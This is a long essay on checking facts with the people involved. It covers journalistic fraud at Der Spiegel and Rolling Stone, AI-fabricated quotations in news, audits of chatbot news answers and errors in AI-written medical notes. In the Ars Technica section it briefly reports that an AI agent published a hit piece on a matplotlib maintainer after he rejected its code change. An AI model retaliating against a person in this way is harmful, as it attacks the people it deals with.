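- Relotius steered him towards trivial points and told him where he needn't look, for example because the local police had supplied the information.

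Where there was no record, checkers were comparing the reporter's text with what the reporter told them. Columbia Journalism Review reported that Relotius also set up fake email addresses and Facebook accounts for invented sources so that he could show them to editors and checkers as evidence.

Lucas Graves, a researcher at Oxford's Reuters Institute, told the Bangor Daily News (2018) that this kind of checking is not designed to catch deliberate fabrication. That excuses only part of the failure, because the commission found that the checker had missed many plain factual errors, which together might have changed the magazine's opinion of Relotius. The head of the department agreed that very careful work could have exposed him if someone had been sceptical from the start.

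In *advice for Der Spiegel*, the blogger ayjay partly defends the editors, arguing that they have to trust the reporters they send abroad. Making reporters photograph every place they visit, or sending a checker with them, would be expensive and would sour relations with honest reporters. But a phone call is much cheaper. Relotius described a woman who travelled around the United States to witness executions, and Brookings notes that a diligent checker would at least have contacted her to confirm that she existed.

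When the magazine finally checked a story with its subject abroad, distance and language caused little difficulty. Kathryn Rawlins, an Englishwoman, had kept a First World War grenade in her home as a vase. Relotius exchanged emails with her in 2015 and spoke to her briefly, then apparently took most of his details from British newspapers. After the scandal, the magazine asked Rawlins to read the German article with translation software. She found the main error, the claim that the grenade was live when she called the police. A reader had found mistakes through a simple Google search and reported them the week the story appeared, but the magazine never replied.

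### How a colleague reached the subjects

Juan Moreno, a freelance reporter, exposed Relotius in late 2018 by going to see the people in one of his stories. The two had co-written an article about migrants heading for the American border, with Relotius covering a militia on the Arizona side. Moreno noticed that the man Relotius called Chris Jaeger appeared in *The New York Times* as Chris Maloof. On 18 November he sent his editors the evidence, including Maloof's Instagram profile. The commission thought one message to that profile could have settled the matter.

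The editors instead passed Moreno's email to Relotius and asked him to respond. On a trip to the United States for another assignment, Moreno drove about 700 kilometres from Las Vegas at his own expense to find the militia. Its leader, Tim Foley, said he had never met Relotius and went through the story detail by detail on video. Maloof also said he did not know Relotius, and showed the camera that his hands lacked the tattoos described in the article.

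Even this did not convince the magazine straight away. Relotius produced a forged email from Foley's wife that seemed to confirm a meeting. Ullrich Fichtner, who was about to become an editor-in-chief, wondered what had happened before the camera was switched on and whether Moreno had paid the men. His suspicion was not absurd, since subjects do sometimes lie to a checker. On 13 December the magazine opened Relotius's account and found the original email, in which she had asked how he could write about the militia without having been there. He confessed that day. Two weeks earlier, *Der Spiegel* had printed a cover story that included passages by him from the Pacific nation of Kiribati, which he had never visited.

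### The list from Fergus Falls

Residents of Fergus Falls, a small town in Minnesota, had known about Relotius since the spring of 2017. He had spent five weeks there to write about rural America after Donald Trump's election. His article, which ran that March, contained different kinds of falsehood:

| Claim in the article | What would have exposed it |
|---|---|
| 70.4% of the town voted for Trump (the figure was 62.6%) | Election results |
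| A dark forest stood at the edge of town | A map, or anyone who lived there |
| A sign at the entrance said "Mexicans Keep Out" | Anyone who lived there |
| The city administrator had never seen the ocean | The administrator, or someone who knew him |

Brookings gives the voting figures, and Pulse gives the other three examples. The article also portrayed the administrator as obsessed with guns and unlucky in love. One call to his office would have reached both the subject of these claims and a witness to the missing sign. Community leaders said the same to reporters afterwards, according to DW's *Der Spiegel files suit against fallen star*.

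Michele Anderson, who worked for an arts organisation in the town, complained to the magazine's Twitter account on 7 April 2017 that residents were wondering why Relotius had spent time there "if he was just going to write fiction". Nobody at *Der Spiegel* noticed the message. Relotius also interfered with the English translation of at least six of his stories, including this one, which made the people in them less likely to read what he had written.

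Most residents were annoyed but did not know what they could do, and let it go. Anderson and a friend, Jake Krohn, compiled a list of the article's falsehoods and published it in December 2018, the same week that the magazine announced the fraud. This was 20 months after Anderson's message, and *Der Spiegel* had acted because of Moreno's work rather than her message. The magazine sent its Washington bureau chief to Fergus Falls within days. He spent nearly four days on interviews and wrote a far more positive account, according to Star Tribune's *German magazine takes another shot at accurately profiling Fergus Falls*.

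### *Rolling Stone* and the people it did not call

"A Rape on Campus", by Sabrina Rubin Erdely, appeared in *Rolling Stone* in November 2014. In it, Jackie, a student at the University of Virginia, said that several men had raped her at a fraternity party two years earlier. Other reporters soon raised doubts, and no credible evidence for the assault described in the article ever emerged. The magazine asked the Columbia Journalism School to find out what had gone wrong. Coronel, Coll and Kravitz, who carried out the school's review, had access to Erdely's records and drafts and took no payment beyond expenses.

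Their review names several people who could have stopped the story:

| Person | What the article said | What a proper enquiry would have found |
|---|---|---|
| Three friends who met Jackie that night | They worried about the social cost of reporting a rape, and one later refused an interview out of loyalty to his fraternity | All three would have talked. They remembered a different story from Jackie, and the friend said nobody had asked him for an interview |
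| The fraternity | It held a party on the night of the assault | It had no record of an event that night, and no member who worked as a lifeguard at the university pool |
| "Drew", a lifeguard and fraternity member | He led Jackie to the men who raped her | Erdely did not know his full name. When Jackie supplied one after publication, Erdely could not connect it to the pool or the fraternity |

Erdely wrote to the fraternity, but she asked only for comment on allegations of gang rape and gave no date or other detail that its president could have checked. iMediaEthics' *Rolling Stone UVA Rape Report out* notes that the magazine admitted it had never contacted the students accused of the assault.

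In December 2014 *Rolling Stone* said it had honoured Jackie's request not to contact the man she said had organised the attack, because she feared retaliation. Its editors later said they had been too deferential to someone they believed was a rape victim. The review accepts this explanation only in part, because Jackie never asked the magazine not to contact her three friends. Erdely had worried that Jackie would stop cooperating if the magazine bypassed her. Steve Coll, who co-wrote the review, told Columbia Journalism Review that the handling of these friends was the most important single failure.

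The fact-checker at *Rolling Stone* noted on a draft that the friend who had supposedly refused an interview had not spoken to the magazine, and that his words came from Jackie. She asked whether anyone could confirm the quotes with him, but her superiors decided to go ahead. The checker had also spent more than four hours on the phone with Jackie, who corrected small details and seemed convincing. A long call to the person who supplied a story can show that she tells it consistently, but not that it is true. To check what the article said about the friends and the fraternity, the magazine needed to hear from them.

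A week after publication, Erdely asked Jackie for the lifeguard's name again, and Jackie was unsure how to spell it. Erdely later said this alarmed her. In *At Rolling Stone, doubt preceded publication*, Kennedy (2015) uses the same passage of the review to argue that Erdely must have had doubts before the article went to press. According to PBS NewsHour's *Highly anticipated review of Rolling Stone campus rape story released*, the magazine's first note to readers said that its trust in Jackie had been "misplaced", but it removed the line after critics accused it of blaming Jackie.

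### Different obstacles to the same call

*Der Spiegel*'s rules for features did not require calling the subjects, so no one had to decide against it, and the checker could do his job as he understood it without noticing that anything was missing. A routine requirement to contact subjects would have helped. At *Rolling Stone*, the missing call was visible in the margin of the draft, and senior staff chose to publish without it. That magazine needed a rule about who could waive the call and what should happen to a claim that nobody had put to the person concerned.

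Concern for a source can be a good reason not to call someone. If a call might put a woman at risk from a man she has accused, the magazine can leave out the accusation, or attribute the account to her and tell readers that it did not approach him. *Rolling Stone* did neither clearly. It printed the friend's supposed refusal as though a reporter had asked him, which hid from readers that no reporter had.

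The two magazines also differed in how quickly their subjects could respond. The people in "A Rape on Campus" read English and lived where the story was national news, and the article was discredited in just over two weeks. The people in Fergus Falls appeared in a foreign-language magazine that few of their neighbours would see. Publication alone exposes errors only if the subjects can read the text and someone listens to them.

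Der Spiegel's commission proposed choosing a page of each issue at random and checking the story on it more thoroughly. The checker would ask the author for notes, photographs, recordings and contact details for the people in the story. Long features would be chosen more often than short items because they fill more pages. A feature filling six pages of a 120-page issue would have a 5% chance of selection, and a reporter who wrote 20 of them would have about a 64% chance of at least one check. The contact details might lead to accounts the author had created himself, as Relotius did, so the checker would also need to find the person by some other route.

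## AI-written quotations and news summaries checked by the people quoted

Claas Relotius invented quotations on purpose, but a reporter who uses a language model can print an invented quotation without meaning to deceive anyone, because the model may put quotation marks around words that nobody said. This happened at a small Wyoming newspaper in 2024, and in early 2026 at an American technology site and in the newsletter of a prominent European editor. At the technology site, the man quoted pointed out the invented quotations himself. In the other two cases, another journalist became suspicious, and the people quoted then confirmed that they had not said the words.

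### The *Cody Enterprise*

Aaron Pelczar was 40 and new to journalism when the *Cody Enterprise* hired him in June 2024. Staff at the *Powell Tribune*, a rival paper about 20 miles away, soon noticed his style. According to Wyoming Public Media's *An AI scandal in a Wyoming newsroom sparks talks*, the *Tribune*'s editor read out a story about a fatal shooting in Yellowstone National Park, which ended by calling the incident a "stark reminder" of how unpredictable people are. CJ Baker, a reporter at the *Tribune*, recognised this as the kind of moral that chatbots add. Pelczar's story about a parade ended with a sentence explaining that it was structured to put the most important information first.

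Baker did not consider a rival's use of AI to be news in itself. He began to investigate after a story on 29 July about a hunter sentenced for poaching elk. It quoted a prosecutor and a game warden, who both sounded like a press release, but the authorities had not issued one. Baker asked them where the quotations came from, then went back through Pelczar's other stories and contacted more of the people in them. Baker's *After getting caught fabricating quotes, Cody reporter resigns* (2024) gives the replies of seven people, two of whom answered through a spokesperson:

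| Person quoted | Topic of the story | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Larry Eichele, prosecutor | Elk poaching | He had not said it |
| Travis Crane, game warden | Elk poaching | He had never spoken to the *Enterprise* about the case |
| Mark Gordon, governor of Wyoming | Federal rules on working in heat | His spokesman was at first unsure where the quotation came from, and later said Gordon had never commented on the rules |
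| Brandon McArtor, shop owner | Alleged embezzlement at his shop | He "very well could have said" the words, but hadn't |
| Robert Lunsford, American Meteor Society | A meteor shower | He had never spoken to Pelczar. The words might come from an interview with another outlet, but weren't exactly what he had said there |
| Christopher Conselice, astronomer | A meteor shower | He had never said anything similar to anyone |
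| Lauren Stanton, raccoon researcher | Raccoon intelligence | She had not given the quotation to Pelczar or anyone else |

Pelczar first told Baker that the quotations in the poaching and embezzlement stories came from court records, but later admitted that he couldn't find them there either. On Friday 2 August, Baker met him and his editor, Chris Bacon. Pelczar said that an AI tool might have made up the disputed statements, and he resigned the same day. Within a week, the *Enterprise* had removed most of the quotations from its website, added editor's notes and printed a correction.

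That was ten days after the poaching story, but the governor's false quotation about the heat rules had been in print since 10 July. His staff first heard about it from Baker, according to the Associated Press story *Reporter caught using artificial intelligence to create fake stories and quotes* (Hanson, 2024). Conselice works in Manchester, England, and Stanton in California, so neither was likely to come across a small Wyoming newspaper.

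Bacon then reviewed everything Pelczar had written. By 13 August he had found seven stories with AI-generated quotations from six people, one fewer than Baker had. He could not finish the review without asking the people quoted what they had said. In his apology in *Eating crow*, he named several of them and added anyone he had "not yet been able to confirm as misquoted".

A search alone exposed some of the other errors. Pelczar had attributed praise for the incoming director of the state's wildlife department to the governor, but the previous director appears to have said it in 2019. Pelczar also took a bull rider's remark from a 2017 newspaper interview without saying so. A search can find a real quotation that has been published, but an empty result could mean either that the quotation was invented or that the person said it over the phone.

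### Ars Technica

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a popular tool for drawing charts. In February 2026 he rejected a code change from an AI agent, a program that can act online by itself, and a post attacking him then appeared on the agent's website. He described the episode on his blog, and on Friday 13 February the technology site Ars Technica quoted the blog in an article about it.

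404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reports that the withdrawn article attributed fabricated quotations to Shambaugh, including a prediction that "the boundary between human intent and machine output will grow harder to trace". In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh wrote that he had never said these things, that Ars Technica had not contacted him, and that it should issue a correction.

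Ars Technica removed the article within hours. TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* (2026) says the removal took two days, but a reader commenting on Shambaugh's blog copied a notice that Ars Technica's staff had posted on the Friday, which supports 404 Media's earlier date. On the Sunday, the editor-in-chief, Ken Fisher, apologised to Shambaugh and confirmed that an AI tool had fabricated the quotations. He added in Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026) that a review of recent work had found no other cases. The site later fired Benj Edwards, the reporter responsible.

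Shambaugh knew he hadn't written the quotations, but he could only guess how they arose, and his guess was probably wrong. Because his blog blocks AI programs, he thought a chatbot had failed to open the page and made something up. Edwards, the reporter, gave a different account. He was ill with a fever and had asked one AI tool to extract exact quotations from the post. When it refused because the post discussed harassment, he pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why, and ended up with a paraphrase that he mistook for Shambaugh's own words.

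The false quotations were attributed to a public web page, so Edwards, his co-author or any reader could have checked them without contacting anyone. The only doubt left by the comparison was whether Shambaugh had edited his post after Ars Technica quoted it. The reader who copied the staff notice had wondered about that, and Shambaugh's statement ruled it out.

A newsroom that does write to the subject may not get an answer. 404 Media's reporter contacted Shambaugh the same Friday and heard nothing back.

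### Peter Vandermeersch

Peter Vandermeersch edited NRC, a leading Dutch newspaper, and later ran the Irish arm of its owner, Mediahuis. In October 2025 he started a newsletter about journalism as a Mediahuis fellow, and some of the group's newspapers reprinted his posts. One theme of the newsletter was the need to maintain standards in the age of AI.

Menno van den Bos, a Dutch freelancer, became suspicious of a post by Peter Vandermeersch about Journalism 2050, a project of Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) and Columbia University's Tow Center. He could not find the post's quotations, attributed to eight commentators, in the project or anywhere else. In early March 2026 he asked CJR and the Tow Center about them. One of the eight was Emily Bell, a Columbia professor who co-hosts the project's podcast. Vandermeersch quoted her as saying that "the next frontier of journalism is not immersive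 technology, but immersive understanding". When NRC asked if she had said this, she answered, "I certainly hope not, because it makes me sound like an idiot", according to The Irish Times' *Peter Vandermeersch controversy illustrates AI challenge more vividly than anything he wrote* (2026).

NRC found dozens of false quotations in 15 of Vandermeersch's 53 posts. Desmarais (2026) reported for Euronews, in *Senior European journalist suspended for publishing AI-generated quotes*, that seven of the people quoted confirmed to the newspaper that they had never made the statements. On 19 March, about two weeks after van den Bos wrote to Columbia, Mediahuis announced that it had suspended Vandermeersch. The *Sunday Independent* and the *Belfast Telegraph* took down the posts they had reprinted.

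The errors could have become public sooner. In *I am admitting my mistake* (2026), Vandermeersch admitted that he had known for months that some quotations were wrong but had not corrected them. He had worked from AI summaries of reports, and wrote that language models produce "irresistible quotes". The editors of the Irish newspapers had reported to him until the previous autumn, and The Irish Times asked why he had not warned them.

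Vandermeersch also wrote that he should have presented the words as paraphrases. Bell rejects this in CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026), because there was no statement to paraphrase. According to the Irish Times, the AI tools may have invented whole quotations, or Vandermeersch may have put quotation marks around a summary of someone's views. Bell can confirm that she didn't say the sentence, but nobody can tell which mistake produced it without seeing Vandermeersch's exchanges with the chatbots.

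### Quotations that people might have said

Bacon told the Associated Press that the people he contacted in Cody thought the false quotations sounded like something they would say. He had let the quotations into the paper, so he had a reason to stress this. But McArtor said much the same to the rival newspaper, and Baker reports that a couple of people did not necessarily disagree with the words attributed to them. Conselice and Bell, however, did not recognise themselves at all.

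Readers accept quotations like these because they sound like something the speaker would say. The prosecutor's supposed remark that a conviction "sends a clear message" could have come from almost any prosecutor.

People may also fail to recognize that a plausible quotation attributed to them is invented. At Cody, McArtor could reject his because he had never spoken to Pelczar. If he had given a ten-minute interview, he would have had to remember whether he called the theft "incredibly disheartening" or only felt that it was. The three cases don't test how often people in that situation would accept an invented quotation. But people who often speak in public can't remember every remark, and several were unsure even without an interview to remember. Lunsford wondered whether his quotation came from a conversation with another outlet, and the governor's spokesman could not immediately rule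 his out. Bell disliked her sentence but still searched for where she might have said it.

The answer also depends on the question. McArtor's reply to Baker suggests how he would have responded to three versions:

| Question | McArtor's likely answer |
|---|---|
| Did you find the theft disheartening? | Yes |
| Does this sound like something you would say? | Yes |
| Did you speak to this reporter? | No |

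*The New Yorker*'s checkers ask the speaker something close to the first question, which would not have caught this false quotation. The third question works better because most people remember whether they gave an interview more reliably than they remember their exact words. The third question doesn't help when a quotation comes from a blog post or a podcast, and the checker should then ask the writer for the link.

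Baker's calls also had an advantage over a routine check because the people he reached had no reason to protect Pelczar and nobody had yet offered them an explanation. If a publisher makes a friendly request to approve a flattering quotation, some people may approve it because they like it. Palmer's interviewees forgave mistakes in articles that served their purposes, which gives some reason to expect this.

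### CNET's errors in arithmetic

Checking is easier when the facts are public, as an earlier case shows. CNET, an American technology site, used an AI system to write 77 articles, mostly explaining personal finance. In January 2023, after the news site Futurism reported mistakes, CNET reviewed all 77 and corrected 41 of them, or 53%.

One article said a saver who deposited $10,000 at 3% interest would earn $10,300 in the first year. The saver would actually earn $300, since $10,300 is the total in the account. Connie Guglielmo, then CNET's editor-in-chief, said a small number of articles needed substantial correction, while others had incomplete company names, transposed numbers or vague wording.

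An editor with a calculator and a search engine can find most errors of this kind. CNET's editors missed them before publication even though they had access to the facts, but they were able to check all 77 articles once they decided to look. They could not have learned from the same review whether McArtor spoke to a reporter.

### How broadcasters graded AI answers about the news

Many people now read the news in chatbot answers. In 2025, the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, tested such answers. The graders were journalists at the organisations whose reporting the chatbots were supposed to use.

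EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) describes the procedure:

1. The researchers chose 30 questions that audiences had typed into search engines, such as "Why did Justin Trudeau resign?". They did not select for difficulty.
2. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put the questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity between 24 May and 10 June 2025. Each question began with a request to use that broadcaster's reporting where possible.
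3. The broadcasters temporarily lifted any technical blocks that stopped the assistants from reading their articles.
4. A total of 271 journalists graded 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had produced them. They looked at accuracy, sourcing, the separation of fact from opinion, context, and whether the assistant had added opinions to the broadcaster's reporting.

The graders called a problem "significant" if it could, for example, materially mislead a reader. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers, and at least a minor problem in 81%. Sourcing was the most common cause, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20% and context at 14%.

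| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem | Significant error in a quotation (answers with quotations only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 11% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 4% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 20% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 11% |
| All | 45% | 31% | 12% |

When the EBU announced these results in *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), it said in the headline that assistants misrepresent news content 45% of the time. This overstates the result, because the 45% includes answers whose only serious fault was a missing or irrelevant link. Gemini did poorly largely because it gave no direct link in 42% of its answers, while its accuracy was about the same as that of the other assistants. The request to use a particular broadcaster may also have led it to write phrases like "according to CBC News" above a list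 of links to other outlets.

Of the 1,053 answers that contained quotations, the appendix records lesser errors in 28%, in addition to the 12% with significant errors, so about four in ten got at least one quotation wrong. Some of these quotations were invented, and others were paraphrases inside quotation marks, like Edwards's mistake. A British trade union leader had said that her members "can't afford to have savage pay cuts", and Perplexity changed this to "cannot withstand drastic pay reductions". She would probably agree with both sentences, but the BBC's journalist could tell them apart because the original was in a BBC article.

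In 87 of the 128 answers with a significant quotation error, the assistant had cited the grader's own organisation for at least one faulty quotation. In these cases, the broadcaster was checking a claim about what it had published. A Georgian broadcaster found an answer in which Perplexity noted that the broadcaster's website had nothing about Elon Musk giving a Nazi salute, and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, Musk had not given one.

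The journalists had the published articles, so they could check whether an assistant's answer matched them. They did not ask the speakers, so an assistant that copied a misquotation from an article would have passed. Misquotation was a common error in Maier's survey.

The graders also had an interest in the outcome. Public broadcasters worry about losing audiences to AI assistants, and the EBU was pressing regulators to act. Hiding the assistants' names kept graders from favouring one over another, but not from judging all of them too harshly. Project teams at each broadcaster then checked whether there was clear evidence for each significant problem, which would have removed some unfair complaints, but less effort went into looking for problems that graders had missed. The journalists also didn't grade human-written answers on the same form, so we can't tell how far ordinary journalism would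 have fallen short of the study's standards.

### What has changed since the study

The BBC had run a similar test on its own in December 2024. In the BBC's results alone, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37% in about six months, and the share with significant accuracy problems from 31% to 25%. The first test used paid versions of some assistants and the second used free ones, so these numbers may understate how much the products improved. The question sets also differed, and the samples were fairly small, at 362 and 237 answers.

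The EBU said in October 2025 that it was looking for ways to repeat the study regularly. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) was still citing the 2025 results the following July. By then, the share of people using chatbots for news had reached 10%, up from 7% a year earlier. The study tested versions that are now several generations old, including GPT-4o in ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so its 45% figure does not describe today's assistants.

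A test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that monitors misinformation, had more favourable results. Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, reports that they based their questions on falsehoods spread by China, Iran and Russia. Popular chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than search engines, although the AI summaries above search results did worse. The assistants had to recognise false stories already in circulation, which is a different task from reproducing what a particular article said.

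In *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (2026), Jordaan describes chatbots that state facts correctly but fail on context and judgement.

### Authors who graded summaries of their own work

Some researchers have gone further than the broadcasters by asking the person who wrote a text to judge the summary. For *TLDR* (2020), Isabel Cachola and colleagues trained models to summarise a scientific paper in one sentence. They checked the summaries by emailing the papers' authors and asking them to rate each one as false or misleading, partially accurate, or mostly correct. Any specialist could have done this by reading the paper closely, but the authors already knew what it said. Asking them mainly reduced the time and expertise needed, so it helped with a capability gap more than an access gap.

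Unpublished fiction comes closer to private knowledge. In *Reading Subtext* (2024), Melanie Subbiah and colleagues asked writers for short stories that had never been online, so the models could not have seen the stories or any discussion of them in training. GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 summarised the stories, and the writers judged the summaries. All three models misstated something in more than half of their summaries and struggled with meaning that a story only implied, but at their best they analysed the themes thoughtfully.

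A writer knows what a story was meant to imply, while other readers can only infer it. The writer can therefore judge well whether a summary captures that intention, but not always whether it is fair to the text, because writers may fault a summary for missing something they never wrote down. Subbiah and colleagues also had language models rate the summaries, and those ratings did not correlate well with the writers' ratings.

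## AI-written medical notes and the patients they describe

An AI scribe is a program that listens to a medical appointment and drafts the doctor's note. About 70% of physicians at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) use one, as did 40% of the 598 British general practitioners (GPs) in a recent survey, according to Medical Economics' *AI scribes fail to note patient experiences, U.K. review finds* (2026). The doctor signs the note, other clinicians rely on it to treat the patient, and the patient can often read it online. In a survey about notes that clinicians had written themselves, about one in five patients who had read their notes said they had found a mistake. No published trial appears to have asked patients to check notes written by AI.

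### From the conversation to the medical record

American hospitals describe much the same steps:

1. The clinician asks the patient's permission and records the conversation, often on a phone.
2. Software turns the recording into a draft note.
3. The clinician reviews and edits the draft, then adds it to the medical record.
4. The patient can read the note through an online portal.
5. The hospital deletes the recording.

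UVA Health and UCSF Health explain the process on their pages for patients. UChicago Medicine keeps recordings for a week at most (*AI in the exam room*), UC Davis Health deletes them within 10 days (2025), and Carilion Clinic keeps them for up to 30 days (*AI-Supported Clinical Notes*).

A specialist, an insurer, a court or another AI program may read an AI-written note years later. Slides published by the National Academies describe "laundered history", in which an AI summary of a patient's earlier notes repeats an old error as confirmed fact.

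### What the clinician, the recording and the patient know

Suppose a scribe drafts a note about a man with a sore wrist. The clinician, the recording and the patient would each be useful for checking different parts of it:

| Draft note | What the clinician knows | What the recording contains | What the patient knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No pain at night" | What she heard | What he said | Whether his wrist hurts at night |
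| "Wrist swollen on examination" | What she saw | Only what she said aloud | Whether she examined his wrist |
| "Takes ibuprofen daily" | What she prescribed | What he said | What he takes |
| "Discussed risks of steroid injection" | What she remembers saying | What she said | What he remembers hearing |
| "Probable tendonitis" | Her reasons | The diagnosis, if she mentioned it | Whether she told him |

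A recording can be used to check only what the patient and clinician said. If the patient says he takes ibuprofen every day but stopped last month, an accurate summary of the conversation will still be wrong about him. Maxim Topaz, a researcher at Columbia University, told Federal Practitioner that the recording also lacks anything the clinician noticed but did not say aloud.

The clinician is usually the better judge of the diagnosis. But a patient with a wrist problem can say whether the note matches what the clinician told him, and only he knows how his wrist feels at night.

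### What patients found in notes written by clinicians

The best evidence on patients checking their medical notes comes from *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors* (Bell, Delbanco and colleagues, 2020). Between June and October 2017, the researchers invited 136,815 patients of three American health systems who had used their online portal in the previous year to take a survey. Of the 29,656 who responded (21.7%), 22,889 had read at least one note and answered the questions about mistakes.

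Of these note readers, 21.1% had found what they thought was a mistake, not counting spelling and typing errors, and another 13.1% weren't sure. Among those who had found a mistake, 42.3% called the worst one serious, including 9.9% who called it very serious. So about 9% of all note readers had found a mistake they considered serious.

The survey asked whether patients had ever found a mistake, and half of them had read at least four notes in the past year. The 21.1% is a share of patients, not notes, so it is not directly comparable to an error rate for AI-written notes.

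Two of the health systems also asked patients to describe the worst mistake in their notes. The researchers sorted 356 descriptions of very serious mistakes by type, placing some under two. The table lists the ten most common types they named, along with evidence that could settle a dispute about each.

| Type of very serious mistake | Share of descriptions | Evidence that could settle it |
|---|---|---|
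| Diagnosis | 27.5% | Test results, another clinician's opinion |
| Medical history | 23.9% | The patient, older records |
| Medications or allergies | 14.0% | Prescriptions, and the patient for what they take |
| Tests, procedures or results | 8.4% | The laboratory or scan report |
| Physical examination | 6.7% | The clinician and the patient |
| Social history, such as drinking | 6.7% | Mainly the patient |
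| Conversations the patient says never happened | 6.7% | A recording |
| Information about the wrong patient | 6.5% | The other patient's record |
| Care plan | 4.2% | The clinician |
| Left and right confused | 3.4% | A scan, or a look at the patient |

A pianist saw a doctor about pain in one hand and later read in the medical note that the patient had reported none. Another patient carried a BRCA1 mutation, which raises the risk of breast and ovarian cancer, but the note said the patient did not. A test result could have exposed the second mistake, but recognizing the first depended on knowing what the pianist felt and had said.

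These are all errors as patients perceived them. Bell and colleagues did not compare the patients' descriptions with the medical records, and they accept that some may be disagreements rather than mistakes. The notes also predate AI scribes, and clinicians had typed or dictated them or copied parts from older notes.

Some of the complaints nevertheless resemble the errors that AI scribes make. Patients read about examinations that nobody had done and symptoms they had supposedly denied but had never been asked about. Bell and colleagues cite an earlier study that gives such complaints some support. It compared doctors' notes with recordings made by actors posing as patients and found notes describing things that had not happened during the visit.

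### What happened when patients spoke up

Some clinicians corrected the note quickly. One patient noticed that the summary of a pathology report listed two cancerous lymph nodes, while the full report listed three. The physician had read only the summary and changed the treatment plan after the patient pointed out the third.

Other patients got no reply, or were told that nobody could correct the record. One complained that a note listed "missed appointments" that the clinic had cancelled, but the entry stayed. Another spent months trying to change a statement about whether surgery was possible. The survey did not measure how many patients had reported the mistakes in their records, so it gives no correction rate to compare with the newspapers' 1.9%.

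### Which patients report errors

The share of patients who had found a mistake varied widely between groups:

| Patients | Number | Had found a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| **Education** | | |
| High school or less | 1,456 | 12.0% |
| Some college or technical school | 4,814 | 17.6% |
| Four-year degree | 7,464 | 20.2% |
| Master's degree or doctorate | 8,145 | 25.6% |
| **Health** | | |
| Good or better | 18,437 | 19.9% |
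| Fair or poor | 3,388 | 27.7% |
| **Language at home** | | |
| English | 19,966 | 21.5% |
| Several languages | 1,223 | 17.4% |
| Spanish | 75 | 13.3% |
| Another language | 448 | 11.4% |

Less educated patients probably report fewer errors because they notice fewer of them or are less willing to call something a mistake. Clinicians are unlikely to write more accurate notes about them. Among patients who were health-care workers, 30.9% had found a mistake in their own notes, compared with 19.4% of other patients. This provides some support for the explanation, because health-care workers know how to read the notes, and theirs are probably no less accurate than anyone else's.

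Poor health probably works differently. Sicker patients have longer histories and more medicines, so clinicians have more to get wrong, and these patients also have more reason to read their notes closely.

These differences remained when Bell and colleagues looked only at serious mistakes and adjusted for age, sex, the number of notes read and other factors. Patients with no more than a high-school education were 43% less likely to report a serious mistake than those with a four-year degree. Patients who spoke a language other than English or Spanish at home were 40% less likely to report one than English speakers. Only 75 Spanish speakers took part, so the estimate for them was too uncertain to be useful.

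A hospital that relied on patients to find errors would therefore protect educated English speakers better than others. The survey may understate the problem, because people who don't use a portal could not take part.

British studies found similar obstacles. *Patients' Willingness and Ability to Identify and Respond to Errors* (Lear, Freise and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 445 users of a large patient portal, 17.8% of whom had noticed an error. Most users (61.1%) wanted to flag errors to a health professional, and 20.4% wanted to correct errors themselves, but only 40.7% said they definitely understood what they had read. Native English speakers had about 3.5 times the odds of wanting to flag errors, although the plausible range is 1.1 to 10.8.

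*Assessment of Patients' Ability to Review Electronic Health Record Information* (Freise, Neves and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier survey of the same portal, in which 12.4% of the 210 responses reported an error. The question covered only what people had seen that day, which may be why the figure is lower. Patients said medical terminology was a barrier and asked for plain English.

A patient can have the private knowledge needed to correct a note but be unable to understand what it says. Someone who struggles for breath can't object to "denies dyspnoea" without knowing that dyspnoea means breathlessness. Asking the patient in ordinary words, in their own language, would remove much of this difficulty.

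### An audit of three AI scribes

The most detailed recent study of AI-written notes did not involve patients. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial AI scribes and obtained 565 notes. British clinicians recorded 57 of the consultations with actors as patients, 45 were American outpatient visits, and the researchers wrote the other 40.

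They used AI models both to find errors and to check them:

1. One model went through every note twelve times. It looked for a particular kind of error in eleven of these passes and for anything else in the last. It proposed 13,678 errors.
2. The same model rated how important each one was, which left 5,898.
3. Two models from different companies read the full note and transcript. They had instructions to reject a proposed error if they could defensibly do so.
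4. If the two disagreed, a third model decided.

The panel upheld 618 errors in 177 of the 565 notes (31.3%). Many were the same mistake found in different passes, and Fox and colleagues estimate that about 265 were distinct.

The largest group of errors concerned allergies and medicines. In one case, a clinician prescribed up to two paracetamol tablets at a time, but the note gave half that dose. Scribes also filled gaps with invented details. When a patient's name was inaudible, one note called the patient "Gemzar", a chemotherapy drug. Two products described physical examinations in notes about telephone calls.

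The scribes had no access to patient records, so a scribe used in a hospital might not have to guess names, sexes or dates. Without those errors, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8%. The rate also varied widely between consultations, from 13.5% for one group of scripts to 43.4% for the British recordings, so it is not an estimate for scribes in general.

### Why the error rate ranges from 28% to 97%

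Fox and colleagues then tested how far their result depended on the reviewer. They took 115 of the notes, with 1,295 proposed errors, and compared four ways of judging them:

| Reviewer | Proposed errors upheld | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| Harsher model, told to reject where defensible | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| Gentler model, same instruction | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Full panel | 10.3% | 27.8% |
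| Harsher model, told to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The top and bottom rows use the same model, notes and transcripts, so the instruction alone accounts for the difference between them. The instruction had the most effect when reviewers had to judge how serious a fault was. For example, information under the wrong heading is worth fixing but easier to excuse than a wrong dose. The panel upheld 4.3% of complaints about wrong headings, while the lenient reviewer upheld 88.5%.

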